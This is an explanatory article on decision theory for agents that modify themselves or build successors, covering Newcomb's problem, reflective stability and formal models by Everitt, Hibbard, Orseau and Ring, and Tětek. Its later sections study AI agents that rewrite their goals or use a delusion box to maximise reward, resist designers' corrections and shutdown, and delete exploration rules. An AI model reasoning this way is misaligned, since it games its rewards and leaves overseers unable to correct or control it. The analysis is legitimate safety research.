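# Decision theory for agents that modify themselves or create successor agents

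## What it means to choose one's own successor

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cares about the results of its actions but is unsure what they will be. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most of the theory assumes that the agent who acts tomorrow is the same as the one who acts today. In a smaller body of work, philosophers, economists and computer scientists drop that assumption and study how an agent should choose when its options include changing itself or building another agent to act after it.

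People make such choices on a small scale when they break a habit or write instructions for whoever takes over their job. A computer program with access to its own source code could make much larger changes to itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe that humans can so far make only crude changes to their own brains, and that it would be hard to keep an artificial agent from getting the chance to alter its code and hardware.

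Once an agent can change, the phrase "the agent" becomes ambiguous. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses "agent-moment" for an agent at the time of a single decision, and "agent-over-time" for the collection of agent-moments that we group under one identity. A successor is whatever acts after the present choice, whether a later state of the same agent or something newly built. Self-modification is an action by which one agent-moment changes how later ones choose.

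### Expected utility, policies and discounting

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action.

A courier must decide each morning whether to cover the parcels on an open cart. Covering them takes time, and the day then has a utility of 6 in any weather. Leaving them uncovered has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Half the forecasts are for rain. The probability of rain is 0.8 after a rain forecast and 0.1 after a dry one. Leaving the parcels uncovered therefore has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2 after a rain forecast and 0.9 × 10 = 9 after a dry one, so the courier should cover them only when the forecast is for rain.

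A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might observe. With two forecasts and two actions, the courier has four policies. Covering only when rain is forecast is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 9 = 7.5 a day on average. Always covering is worth 6, never covering is worth 5.5, and covering only when dry weather is forecast is worth 4.

Most agents also care about when the utility arrives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), humans and other animals give more weight to present satisfaction than to future satisfaction. This is called discounting. The simplest scheme multiplies utility by a fixed factor for every step of delay. At a factor of 0.9 per day, a round worth 7.5 tomorrow counts for 6.75 today. Some other schemes make an agent's preferences reverse as a reward draws near.

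Suppose the courier has a bad habit of never covering the load, and could spend this evening practicing the better rule, losing 1 unit of utility today. If we count only tomorrow's round for simplicity, the practice raises its value from 5.5 to 7.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, that gain of 2 is worth 1.8 now, which is more than the 1 unit lost. At a factor of 0.4, it would be worth only 0.8, and the courier would do better to leave the habit alone. Suppose instead that the courier is off tomorrow, and that a stand-in with the same bad habit will push the cart unless someone spends the evening briefing them. The calculation is the same, because in both cases tomorrow's chooser is just another thing that today's action can affect.

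### What an agent can change about itself

Everitt and colleagues model a change of policy by splitting every action into something the agent does to the world and the name of the policy that will pick its next action. They use names because a policy's output includes a choice of policy, so if every policy could be chosen, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent cannot select them. Learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A policy takes the whole history as its input, so a program that behaves differently after a thousand games than after ten may be following one policy throughout.

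An agent might instead change its utility function, and so what it is trying to achieve. A courier who comes to care only about finishing early will stop covering parcels, whatever the forecast. In Everitt and colleagues' model of this case, the second part of each action names a utility function, and the successor then does whatever is best by that function. This model and the one for policy changes allow nearly the same behaviours. For any policy, one can write a utility function that gives full utility when the latest action agrees with the policy and none otherwise. An agent that can rewrite its goals can therefore produce any behaviour it could have produced by rewriting its policy.

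An agent's discount factor is separate from its utility function. A courier whose discount factor fell overnight from 0.9 to 0.4 would like dry parcels as much as before, but would no longer think the next day's round worth an evening's drill. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) lists both the temporal discount and the utility function as things a self-modifying agent could alter.

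That leaves the decision rule, the method by which an agent ranks its actions given its beliefs and utilities. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that "maximise expected utility" is an incomplete instruction, because the agent also needs a way of working out what would happen if it took each action, including the actions it will not take. Two agents with the same beliefs and preferences can choose differently because they work this out differently. The courier's case does not show this, since the rain does not depend on what anyone expects the courier to do. Showing it requires a case in which something does depend on what others expect the agent to do.

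### Newcomb's problem

The standard case comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent who knows the full setup may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

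| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by the outcomes to be expected given that one takes them. It weights each outcome by an ordinary conditional probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

where A is the action and S runs over the possible states of the world. Let the predictor be right 99 per cent of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, and let utility equal dollars. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent that follows EDT takes one box, and it doesn't need an uncanny predictor to do so. With these payoffs any accuracy above 50.05 per cent is enough.

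Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by the outcomes they would cause, so it replaces the conditional probability with the probability that S would hold if the agent did A. Robert Stalnaker proposed this in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. The agent's choice can't change what is already there, so p is the same for both actions. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever the value of p.

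Philosophers still disagree about who is right. One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists usually answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who found $1,000,000 would have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out this reply.

The version in which the agent chooses before the prediction is more revealing for a theory of successors. Suppose a causal decision theorist can rewrite itself in the morning so that it will certainly take one box in the afternoon, and the predictor will examine whatever agent exists after that choice. The rewrite can now causally affect what is in the box. By CDT's own calculation, rewriting is worth $990,000 and staying unchanged is worth $11,000, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the rewrite. If the same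 rewrite is offered an hour after the prediction, the agent turns it down even for free, because it would only lose $1,000 by accepting.

A precommitment is a step taken now that fixes a later choice. The encyclopedia's entry describes a weaker measure, in which the agent cultivates a disposition to take one box but still chooses freely when the time comes. Causal theorists can accept this advice and hold that it is rational to become a one-boxer but irrational to take one box, because these are two acts at different times with different effects. That position is coherent, but it has an odd consequence. The agent's morning and afternoon selves follow the same rule and want the same money, yet they would pay to overrule each other. If it could, the morning self would install a different decision rule, which writers on the subject call the "son of CDT".

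### Staying the same is also a choice

Treating self-modification as an exotic option and staying the same as the default makes sense only for an agent that stands outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates such an agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He watches the screen and presses buttons, and because he is not in the game, he doesn't need to ask whether it might change him. Emmy, the paper's other character, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and is made of the same material as the rest of it, so her actions can affect her own workings as they can anything else. Demski and Garrabrant write that for Emmy there is "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares her goals and making sure that her own goals stay the same.

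*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) formalizes the same idea. In one of its models, the agent's current policy proposes a next policy to the environment, which returns the policy that will actually run. The returned policy may differ from the proposed one. In the final model, the environment also does the agent's computing. Orseau and Ring compare this environment to a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) that keeps the agent on one of its working tapes and can read or overwrite that tape like any other. An agent that expects to be the same tomorrow is therefore making a prediction about one part of the world, and that prediction can be wrong.

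In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) model an action as specifying both what the agent does outwardly and what internal state it is in afterwards. Every action therefore creates a successor, and declining to self-modify is the special case in which the successor has the same code. They call self-modifying and declining to do so "conceptually no different". This lets an agent judge a radical redesign and its own unchanged code with the same tools, but it also means the agent can't trust the unchanged code by default. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, assumes that its later versions will maximise expected utility, whereas an embedded agent needs grounds for believing this about its successors, including copies of itself.

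The two jobs are still not equally hard. An agent that leaves its code alone keeps its goals without having to spell them out, whereas one that builds a successor from scratch must specify what it wants in the design, and it may not know that in any detail. Demski and Garrabrant note that the builder of a separate agent faces this problem more directly. But keeping the same code does not guarantee that the later agent will act as the earlier one wants. The causal decision theorist of the afternoon runs the same code as it did in the morning, and the morning's agent would still pay to have it replaced.

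### Approving a successor like oneself

Since every agent has a successor, we can ask whether any given agent would approve a successor of its own kind. A decision rule or goal is reflectively consistent if an agent that has it can approve a successor that also has it. It meets a stronger condition, reflective stability, if the agent approves only such successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-modifying AI, adds in his entry *reflective stability* that an agent is stable "in some regard". For example, it may insist that its successor share its goals but care little which programming language the successor is written in.

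Goals usually pass the strong test. The standard example, which Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* retells, is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. He refuses it because he foresees that he would kill people after taking it, and he now ranks that outcome very low. The argument works whether or not the goal is good. An agent that wants only paperclips will, for the same reason, build only agents that want paperclips. Agents with a great many incompatible utility functions would each choose to keep their own, so stability is no evidence that a goal is worth having.

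The satisficer passes only the weak test. It accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold and does not look for a better one. Building another satisficer will often reach the threshold, so a satisficer can approve of its own kind. But building a maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, will often reach it too. Stuart Armstrong argued in the 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a maximiser yields at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position, unless others penalise maximisers as such. If so, building the maximiser reaches the threshold whenever building the satisficer does.

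A commenter on the post, BruceyB, described a case where the satisficer has to change. Sally accepts any plan with an expected yield of at least 9 paperclips. She is on a game show where a coin toss either sends her home with 8 paperclips or takes her to a final round. There the host offers her 9 and, if she declines, 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and expect 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, since only that plan meets her threshold. If her threshold were 8.5, both plans would pass, and her rule would give her no reason to prefer either. Whether a satisficer has to change therefore depends on its situation as well as its rule.

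Other commenters thought the case was rigged. One objected that if Sally is satisfied with 9 paperclips, her utility function should stop rising at 9, and then she has no reason to change. Armstrong agreed about the behaviour but replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a capped utility function. Another commenter pointed out that if Sally picked her whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to decline the 9 without rewriting herself. This second objection goes deeper because it attributes her problem to choosing move by move.

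When a Newcomb prediction has not yet been made, CDT does worse than the satisficer. It fails even the weak test because, as Demski and colleagues note, it does not recommend itself. Much of the research on successors is a search for agents that do better. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, gave this search its usual name, "tiling", after the repeating pattern that such agents form.

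Before an agent can evaluate a proposed successor, it has to settle three questions. The first is whether to judge the change by the utilities it has now or by those the successor will have. The choice matters because Gandhi, after taking the pill, might be delighted with the result. The second is who will be choosing later. Sally gets the right answer only because she foresees that a satisficer, and not her present planning self, will respond when the host offers 9. The third is whether the present choice influences only what it causes from now on, or also the prediction that someone has already made about it.

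## How an agent evaluates a change to its own policy or goals

Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill applies to goal-seeking systems in general, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He predicted that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would try to protect its utility function from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

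An agent that finds a faster algorithm benefits for the rest of its existence, but one that alters its goals, even slightly, may spend the rest of its existence working against what it now wants. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. As he puts it, "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". His later essay *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives a milder example, a robot that wants only to win chess games. When someone tries to make it play checkers as well, it resists because it would then play less chess.

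Omohundro doubted that barriers could stop a capable system from modifying itself. If a change served its goals, the system would look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building a separate agent to do what it could not do itself. Everitt and colleagues share this doubt and look instead for agents that could modify themselves in any way but would not choose harmful changes.

Omohundro's argument that an agent will preserve its goals needs two assumptions. The agent has to foresee that a new goal would change what it does, and it has to judge the result by its current goal. For example, an arsonist might offer to make a book-loving agent want to burn books. If the agent judged its future by the new goal, it could accept, since burning books would satisfy that goal. It would also have no reason to refuse if it expected to keep looking after books whatever its goal was. Everitt and colleagues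 prove that goal preservation follows when both assumptions hold and can fail when either is missing.

### Three ways to value the future

At each step of the model, the agent takes an action, which also installs its next policy or utility function, and then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes in return. The agent assigns each possible percept a positive probability that depends on what has happened so far. The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores with a discount factor γ. The largest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

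The model makes two large simplifications. First, the agent can switch at any time to any policy or utility function that has a name, and it always gets the one it picked. Second, modifications have no side effects, since percepts and scores depend only on what the agent does in the world. Everitt and colleagues could have made the utility function penalize self-modification, but some modifications are useful, such as one that makes the agent's code faster, and it would be hard to write a penalty that exempted only those.

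Suppose the agent is considering an action a after a history h. Let h′ be the history once it has acted and seen the percept. Its present policy is π and its present utility function is u, and the action installs π⁺ and u⁺ for the next step. (An agent that installs a utility function thereby also installs a policy that is optimal for it.) Everitt and colleagues define three ways to compute the value Q of the action:

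Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u⁺(h′) + γ V(π, h′)]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ V(π, h′)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ V(π⁺, h′)]

Here E is the average over possible percepts, and V(π, h′) is the value of following policy π from h′ onward. To find V, the agent applies the same formula to the action the policy would take next, and so on.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step by its present utility function and assumes that it will keep following its present policy. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function throughout, but it predicts the future using the policy it will be following at each step. For a hedonistic agent, a new utility function changes both what the successor does and how the agent scores later steps. For an ignorant or realistic agent, a new utility function matters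 only through its effect on the successor's actions, so a change of goal amounts to a change of policy.

### A chess player with access to its own goal

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its designer wants it to win. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

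For example, suppose each step is one game, with a utility of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. An agent that keeps its goal wins 60 per cent of its games, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it rewrites its goal so that every game has a utility of 1 regardless of the result, the total by the new goal is 10. But the agent then has no reason to play well and wins only 10 per cent of its games, which is worth 1 by the old goal.

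| Agent | Value it gives to keeping the goal | Value it gives to the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites the goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent's choice does not depend on these numbers. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). A policy that installs the constant function at every step reaches that total, so it is optimal for every hedonistic agent, whatever its original goal (the paper's Theorem 14). Even an agent that knew how badly it would play afterwards would rewrite its goal, because the new function gives lost games the maximum score.

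What such an agent does next is less certain. Once every outcome scores 1, it may not care whether anyone switches it off. But if someone could restore the old function, later games would score less than 1 again, so the agent would have a reason to prevent that. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues consider, the agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving its score, and it might be hard to stop. They warn that building an agent to maximise its score at each step, as in reinforcement learning (training by reward), gives it an incentive to change its goal.

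The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as it does now, so both options look worth 6. Theorem 15 generalises this. If two policies do the same things in the world and differ only in the successor they install at one step, the agent must value them equally, because it predicts both futures with its present policy and scores them with its present utility function, without considering the successor. The agent has no preference for the rewrite, but any bonus for typing the command, even 0.01, would make it do so and then win one game in ten. Agents designed like Alexei, who stands outside the world of his video game, are typically ignorant in this way because they cannot represent an effect on themselves.

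The realistic agent compares 6 with 1 and keeps its goal. It would change its goal only for a bonus of more than 5. Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the agent's original utility function, which is what the agent maximises. Theorem 16 shows that if the first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every later policy the agent adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

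The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy picks the best available action and is considering a successor that would act badly after one possible percept. The original policy would do strictly better after that percept and at least as well after all the others. The percept has a positive probability, so installing the flawed successor is worth strictly less than installing the original policy. The current policy would therefore not install it. Any successor it does install must act optimally after every percept, and the same reasoning applies when that successor chooses the next one.

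Under the theorem, the agent may still swap its policy for another that is equally good, such as a faster program that plays the same moves. A successor may also contain terrible instructions for situations that the agent's behavior prevents from arising. Because these instructions have no effect on expected utility, the agent has no reason to remove them.

A realistic agent's foresight is also useful when the agent cannot prevent a change of goal. Heinisch's 2012 forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* compared several agents whose utility functions change over time, and a reader proposed a small game to test them. The agent sends A or B at each of two steps. Under its original utility function, AA is worth 10, BB is worth 1, BA is worth 0 and AB is worth −1. Between the two steps, a program rewrites the function so that AA is worth −1 and AB is worth 10. The later self will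 send B whatever the agent sent first, so an agent that foresees the change does better by its original function if it sends B first, which yields 1 instead of −1.

An ignorant agent chooses A first because it expects to choose A again. It ends up with AB, the worst outcome by its original utility function. A realistic agent knows that the second letter will be B, so it chooses B first, because the original function gives BB a value of 1 and AB a value of −1. An agent that judged everything by its final utility function would choose A first, because that function gives AB a value of 10.

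Heinisch listed an agent that ignores the coming change to its utility function, one that adds up the utility it will experience at each step, and one that uses its final utility function for everything. A commenter added the realistic agent, which evaluates the future by its current utility function while knowing that it will make later choices using a different one. The commenter described it as a set of agents, one for each utility function, that use game theory to deal with each other.

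### Earlier proofs and models

Bill Hibbard had already proved a weaker version of Theorem 16. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, each policy also picks its successor, and the value of a policy takes the switch into account, so Hibbard's agent is realistic. His Proposition 4 states that this agent will never modify itself. Suppose it could gain by switching to another policy. After at least one possible observation, that policy would have to do strictly better by choosing an action and a successor worth more than the best pair available, which is impossible.

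The proposition needs a rule for ties. Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, since a change that gains nothing isn't worth the effort. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, has the same rule. Everitt and colleagues object that the result also holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent regards every modification as a tie, so a rule against changing on a tie would stop it from ever modifying itself. Hibbard's argument therefore shows that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself, whereas Theorem 16 covers all optimal policies, however they break ties.

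Hibbard argues that an agent can still improve its beliefs, although Proposition 4 might seem to rule this out. The agent has to look back and compare how well each way of predicting fits the history. It can't evaluate a new way of predicting by looking forward, because it would have to use its old predictions to do so. This kind of learning is already part of the agent's fixed policy, whereas the agent can sensibly evaluate a change of goal or discount factor by looking forward.

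*Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, a 2011 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, presents a scenario they call the Simpleton Gambit. As Heinisch describes it, someone offers the agent maximal utility if it agrees to become a "simpleton" that takes the same default action forever. Heinisch's experience-summing agent accepts when the later gain in experienced utility outweighs the loss by its present standard. The agent that judges by its final utility function always accepts.

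Everitt and colleagues class the value functions in Orseau and Ring's paper as realistic, but an agent that uses them may still accept an offer to become a simpleton in exchange for maximum reward at every step. If the agent's utility is a reward that comes from outside, the deal is worth 1/(1 − γ) by its present utility function, which is the highest possible value, and the agent doesn't need its intelligence to collect the reward. Under Theorem 16, the agent preserves its goal, but it preserves its abilities only as far as the goal requires them.

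The companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau), adds a "delusion box", a device that alters what the agent observes using a program that the agent supplies. An agent that wants reward can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent would otherwise earn an average reward of r per step, and let P be its probability that the box exists. Trying the box is worth at least P per step, and ignoring it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). For a chess-playing agent with an average reward of 0.6, this threshold is about 71 per cent.

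Theorem 16 does not rule this out. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic player will not replace its utility function but might still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins. Whether it does so depends on what the utility function measures. In Omohundro's version, a robot that wants a high number in its register of games won can increase the number directly, but one that wants to win actual games gains nothing by doing so. Hibbard similarly defines utility over the agent's model of its environment, and shows in two examples that such an agent avoids the delusion box because it needs undistorted observations to keep the model accurate.

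Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a special case, the only possible replacement is a simpleton that sets the box to report nothing. The box reports a reward of 1 while the original program is running, and the reward falls to 0 if the simpleton takes over. Maximising reward is then the same as keeping one's code intact, so the best reward seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Ring and Orseau argue for this result but do not prove it rigorously. The outcome is the one Everitt and colleagues feared from hedonistic agents, although the reward seeker's utility function has not changed.

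### What goal preservation costs

A realistic agent would refuse correction by its own designers for the same reason it refuses the arsonist. Suppose the designers of the chess player meant it to divide its time equally between chess and checkers, but forgot to include checkers in its utility function. Playing half as many chess games would reduce its value by the present goal from 6 to 3, so it would resist the repair. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem of corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. Realistic evaluation preserves whatever goal the agent was given, so if that goal is wrong, designers would do better with an agent that was easier to change.

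Omohundro points out, however, that an agent will accept a new goal if refusing would be worse by its old goal. If the designers can credibly threaten to switch the chess player off, it should agree to learn checkers, because by its chess goal learning checkers is worth 3 and being switched off is worth 0.

An agent may also resist changes that its designers planned from the start. Some agents are designed to start with a rough utility function and revise it as they learn what people want. A realistic agent judges these revisions by its current function and will therefore prefer to modify itself to stop learning. This problem comes from replacing the function. An agent with a single function that already covered what it might learn about people's wishes would have a reason to keep learning.

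Exploration raises a similar difficulty. Everitt and colleagues note that even an agent that makes the best use of its beliefs may explore too little and so keep false beliefs about the world. Designers can correct for this by making the agent sometimes act at random. Suppose the chess player has to try a random opening in one game out of twenty, and wins only 40 per cent of those games. It estimates that this lowers its value from 6 to 5.9, so it has a reason to delete the instruction. The estimate may be wrong, but the agent would have to explore to find that out.

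An agent that values survival can fail to learn about its environment because it is protecting its own code. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent believes it is likely enough to be in such an environment, it will never try the action again, so it will not discover if the danger has passed.

The assumption that modifications have no side effects also excludes Newcomb's problem, where the box's contents can depend on the policy the agent has installed, so Theorem 16 does not contradict the case of the causal decision theorist who pays in the morning to become a one-boxer. The same assumption excludes rivals who can tell what an agent wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an agent with a partly visible utility function might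 change it to bargain better or resist blackmail. Philosophers have raised further objections to the idea that a rational agent always preserves its goals.

### Agents that make mistakes

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent never makes a mistake. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but allows four kinds of error. An agent may optimise imperfectly, have slightly wrong utilities, have slightly wrong beliefs, or discount the future too heavily. For each, the paper works out how much value the agent could lose from a given step onward, compared with the best it could do from there.

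| Error | Size of the error | Bound on the loss | Example, with ε = 0.01 and a correct discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation | The total value of the agent's plan is up to ε below the best | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) at step t | 0.01 at first, 100 after about 917 steps |
| Wrong utilities | The score of any step is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | The probability of any next event is off by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 99.5 |
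| Excessive discounting | The agent uses γ where γ* would be correct | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*) | about 42 if the agent uses 0.98 |

In the last row, k is the number of steps the agent's own discounting takes to halve the weight of a reward, about 34 at a discount factor of 0.98. The paper's simplified formula has the wrong sign in the exponent, so the form here follows from its full theorem. The maximum total reward in these examples is 100. If an agent makes all four kinds of error, the bounds add up.

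Only the bound for imperfect optimisation grows with time. An imperfect optimiser will settle for any plan that falls short of the best by no more than ε, measured from the present. A loss of δ that begins t − 1 steps later is discounted to γ^(t−1) × δ, so the agent can accept a successor whose loss at that point is as large as ε/γ^(t−1). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the acceptable loss doubles about every 69 steps. It is 0.03 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 500, and it reaches the ceiling of 100 after about 917.

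Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can do almost this badly even without uncertainty. Their agent has two actions, one worth 1 per step and the other worth nothing, and each policy installs the next in a long chain. With these numbers, the policies for about the first 917 steps take the good action and all later ones take the worthless action, so the agent earns nothing more. At the first step, the lost future rewards are worth only about 100 × 0.99^917, or 0.01, so the first policy counts as nearly perfect. A fixed policy that had to stay within ε of the best in every situation could not fail this way.

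Heavier discounting makes the collapse happen sooner. With the chess player's discount factor of 0.9, the ceiling is only 10, and the bound reaches it after about 66 steps.

Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care less about later steps, they have lost almost nothing, because the loss measured at the start is never more than ε. But if they care about the distant future and used a discount factor only because planning far ahead was too hard to compute, the agent can fail to achieve most of what they wanted while meeting its own standard throughout.

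Errors of knowledge do not build up in this way, because each successor inherits them unchanged. If an agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong utilities, then by Theorem 16 all its successors will be optimal by those same utilities. An error of ε per step can shift the agent's valuation of a plan by up to ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate the plan it chooses by that much and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ).

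These errors can be large even though they stay constant, because a 1 per cent error in the agent's beliefs about each step adds up over a long future. If the error per step is ε, the chance that the predicted history differs from the true one after t steps can be as high as 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Tětek and colleagues give an example in which the agent earns utility only until its first failure. It believes that both of its actions carry a 1 per cent risk of failure at each step, but one carries no risk and the other carries a 2 per cent risk. Since the two look the same to the agent, it may always take the risky one, in which case it loses about two thirds of the total utility, from the start. An agent that could not modify itself would lose just as much. Tětek and colleagues claim only that self-modification does not make the loss worse.

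Comparing the rows of the table is also a little misleading because ε measures different things. For the imperfect optimiser it is 0.01 out of a total of 100, whereas for the agent with wrong utilities it is 0.01 on every step. Tětek and colleagues call an agent "ignorant" only when its beliefs about percepts are wrong. An agent that misjudges what its successor will do counts as an imperfect optimiser instead, because it has picked a worse policy than it could have, so its errors can compound. This may be the most important kind of mistake for a theory of successors.

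When ε is zero, the result for imperfect optimisers reduces to Theorem 16, with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues say that the theorem then holds only "almost surely", meaning except possibly in cases that have probability zero. This qualification makes no difference if every percept has a positive probability, as Everitt and colleagues assume.

All of these bounds describe worst cases. Tětek and colleagues chose worst cases because they wanted to know what one could guarantee about a powerful agent, and they say that not every such agent would do this badly. They also have results for random errors of knowledge. If each utility is equally likely to be ε too high or ε too low, the expected loss in one simple environment is ε/(2(1 − γ)), a quarter of the worst case. They have no such result for imperfect optimisation. The exponential decline in that case depends on a chain of policies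 that puts the whole loss where discounting gives it the least weight. An agent that made mistakes at random might do much better, although Tětek and colleagues suspect that more realistic models would show a similar pattern.

In one respect the bound for imperfect optimisers understates the possible loss, because it holds only on average over what the agent might observe. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, an agent could install a successor that fails completely after one particular percept with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. The expected loss would be just under 0.01, but if the percept occurred, the agent would lose nearly everything at once.

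People could in principle limit the damage by repairing the agent as it declined, but the model doesn't include this, and a realistic agent would tend to resist being repaired. Tětek and colleagues also ask whether an agent that knew how error-prone it was would be more reluctant to modify itself. They point out that this knowledge might not help, because the agent would make the same kind of mistakes when reasoning about its own mistakes.

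## When an agent has reason to change its own goals

A realistic agent turns down a new goal if the goal can affect the world only through what the agent's successor does. But other agents may find out what an agent wants and treat it differently as a result, and its present goal can then give it a reason to adopt another one.

### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) takes a case from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining. An armed man breaks into a house and orders the owner to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The man says he will start shooting the owner's children one by one unless he has the gold in five minutes. Handing it over would be a mistake, because the family could describe the man's car to the police, so he would probably kill them all before leaving. Ignoring the threat would also be a mistake, since he may well shoot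 one child to show that he means it.

The owner drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He is soon reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out in agony and asks for more. No threat can now make him open the safe. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because he seems unlikely to note down the number of the robber's car. All the robber can do is flee.

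Parfit argues that, on any plausible theory of rationality, it was rational for the owner to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". The case is a counterexample to the principle that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then it can't be irrational to act on it. It was rational for the owner to acquire his motives, and it would be irrational to get rid of them while the robber is in the house, but it is still irrational for him to act on them by begging the robber to shoot his children.

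A motive can also benefit an agent when nobody else is responding to it. Parfit's character Kate is a writer who thinks that only happiness is good for her, but her strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, which she considers irrational. She could avoid this if she cared less about the books, but her work would then bore her and she would be worse off overall. By her own theory, she should keep the desire. The case depends on human psychology, because Kate has to care about the books for their own sake to enjoy writing them. An agent that could work equally well at anything its utility function favoured would not need such a desire, but it might still have reason to change its goals if others, such as a robber, would respond to them.

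### A promise backed by a new goal

Miller and colleagues imagine a program with roughly human-level intelligence that wants only paperclips. Its programmers are thinking of turning it off. The program considers promising to give weight to their welfare, but realises that its future self would break the promise unless it first changed its utility function. Parfit describes the same difficulty for people who never do what they believe would be worse for themselves. If nobody could lie convincingly, such people could not join any agreement that relied on their word, so they would do better to become trustworthy.

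Suppose a machine wants only paperclips and has enough wire to make 10. A supplier offers to send wire for 100 more if the machine promises to use 30 paperclips' worth of it to make nails for the supplier. The supplier has to ship first, and the two will never deal again. Once the wire arrives, the machine can make 110 paperclips by breaking its promise and only 80 by keeping it. The supplier can read the machine's utility function, so it foresees the cheating and sends nothing, and the machine makes only 10 paperclips.

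Now suppose that before the supplier looks, the machine rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 50 paperclips. After delivery, keeping the promise will score 80 and breaking it will score 110 − 50 = 60. The supplier sees this and ships the wire. By the machine's original goal, 80 paperclips are better than 10, so a realistic agent would make the change.

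The machine will not change back once it has the wire, because it would judge that move by its new utility function, which still penalizes the broken promise and gives a score of 60. Any penalty above 30 would have worked. With a smaller one, the machine would cheat, so the supplier would keep its wire.

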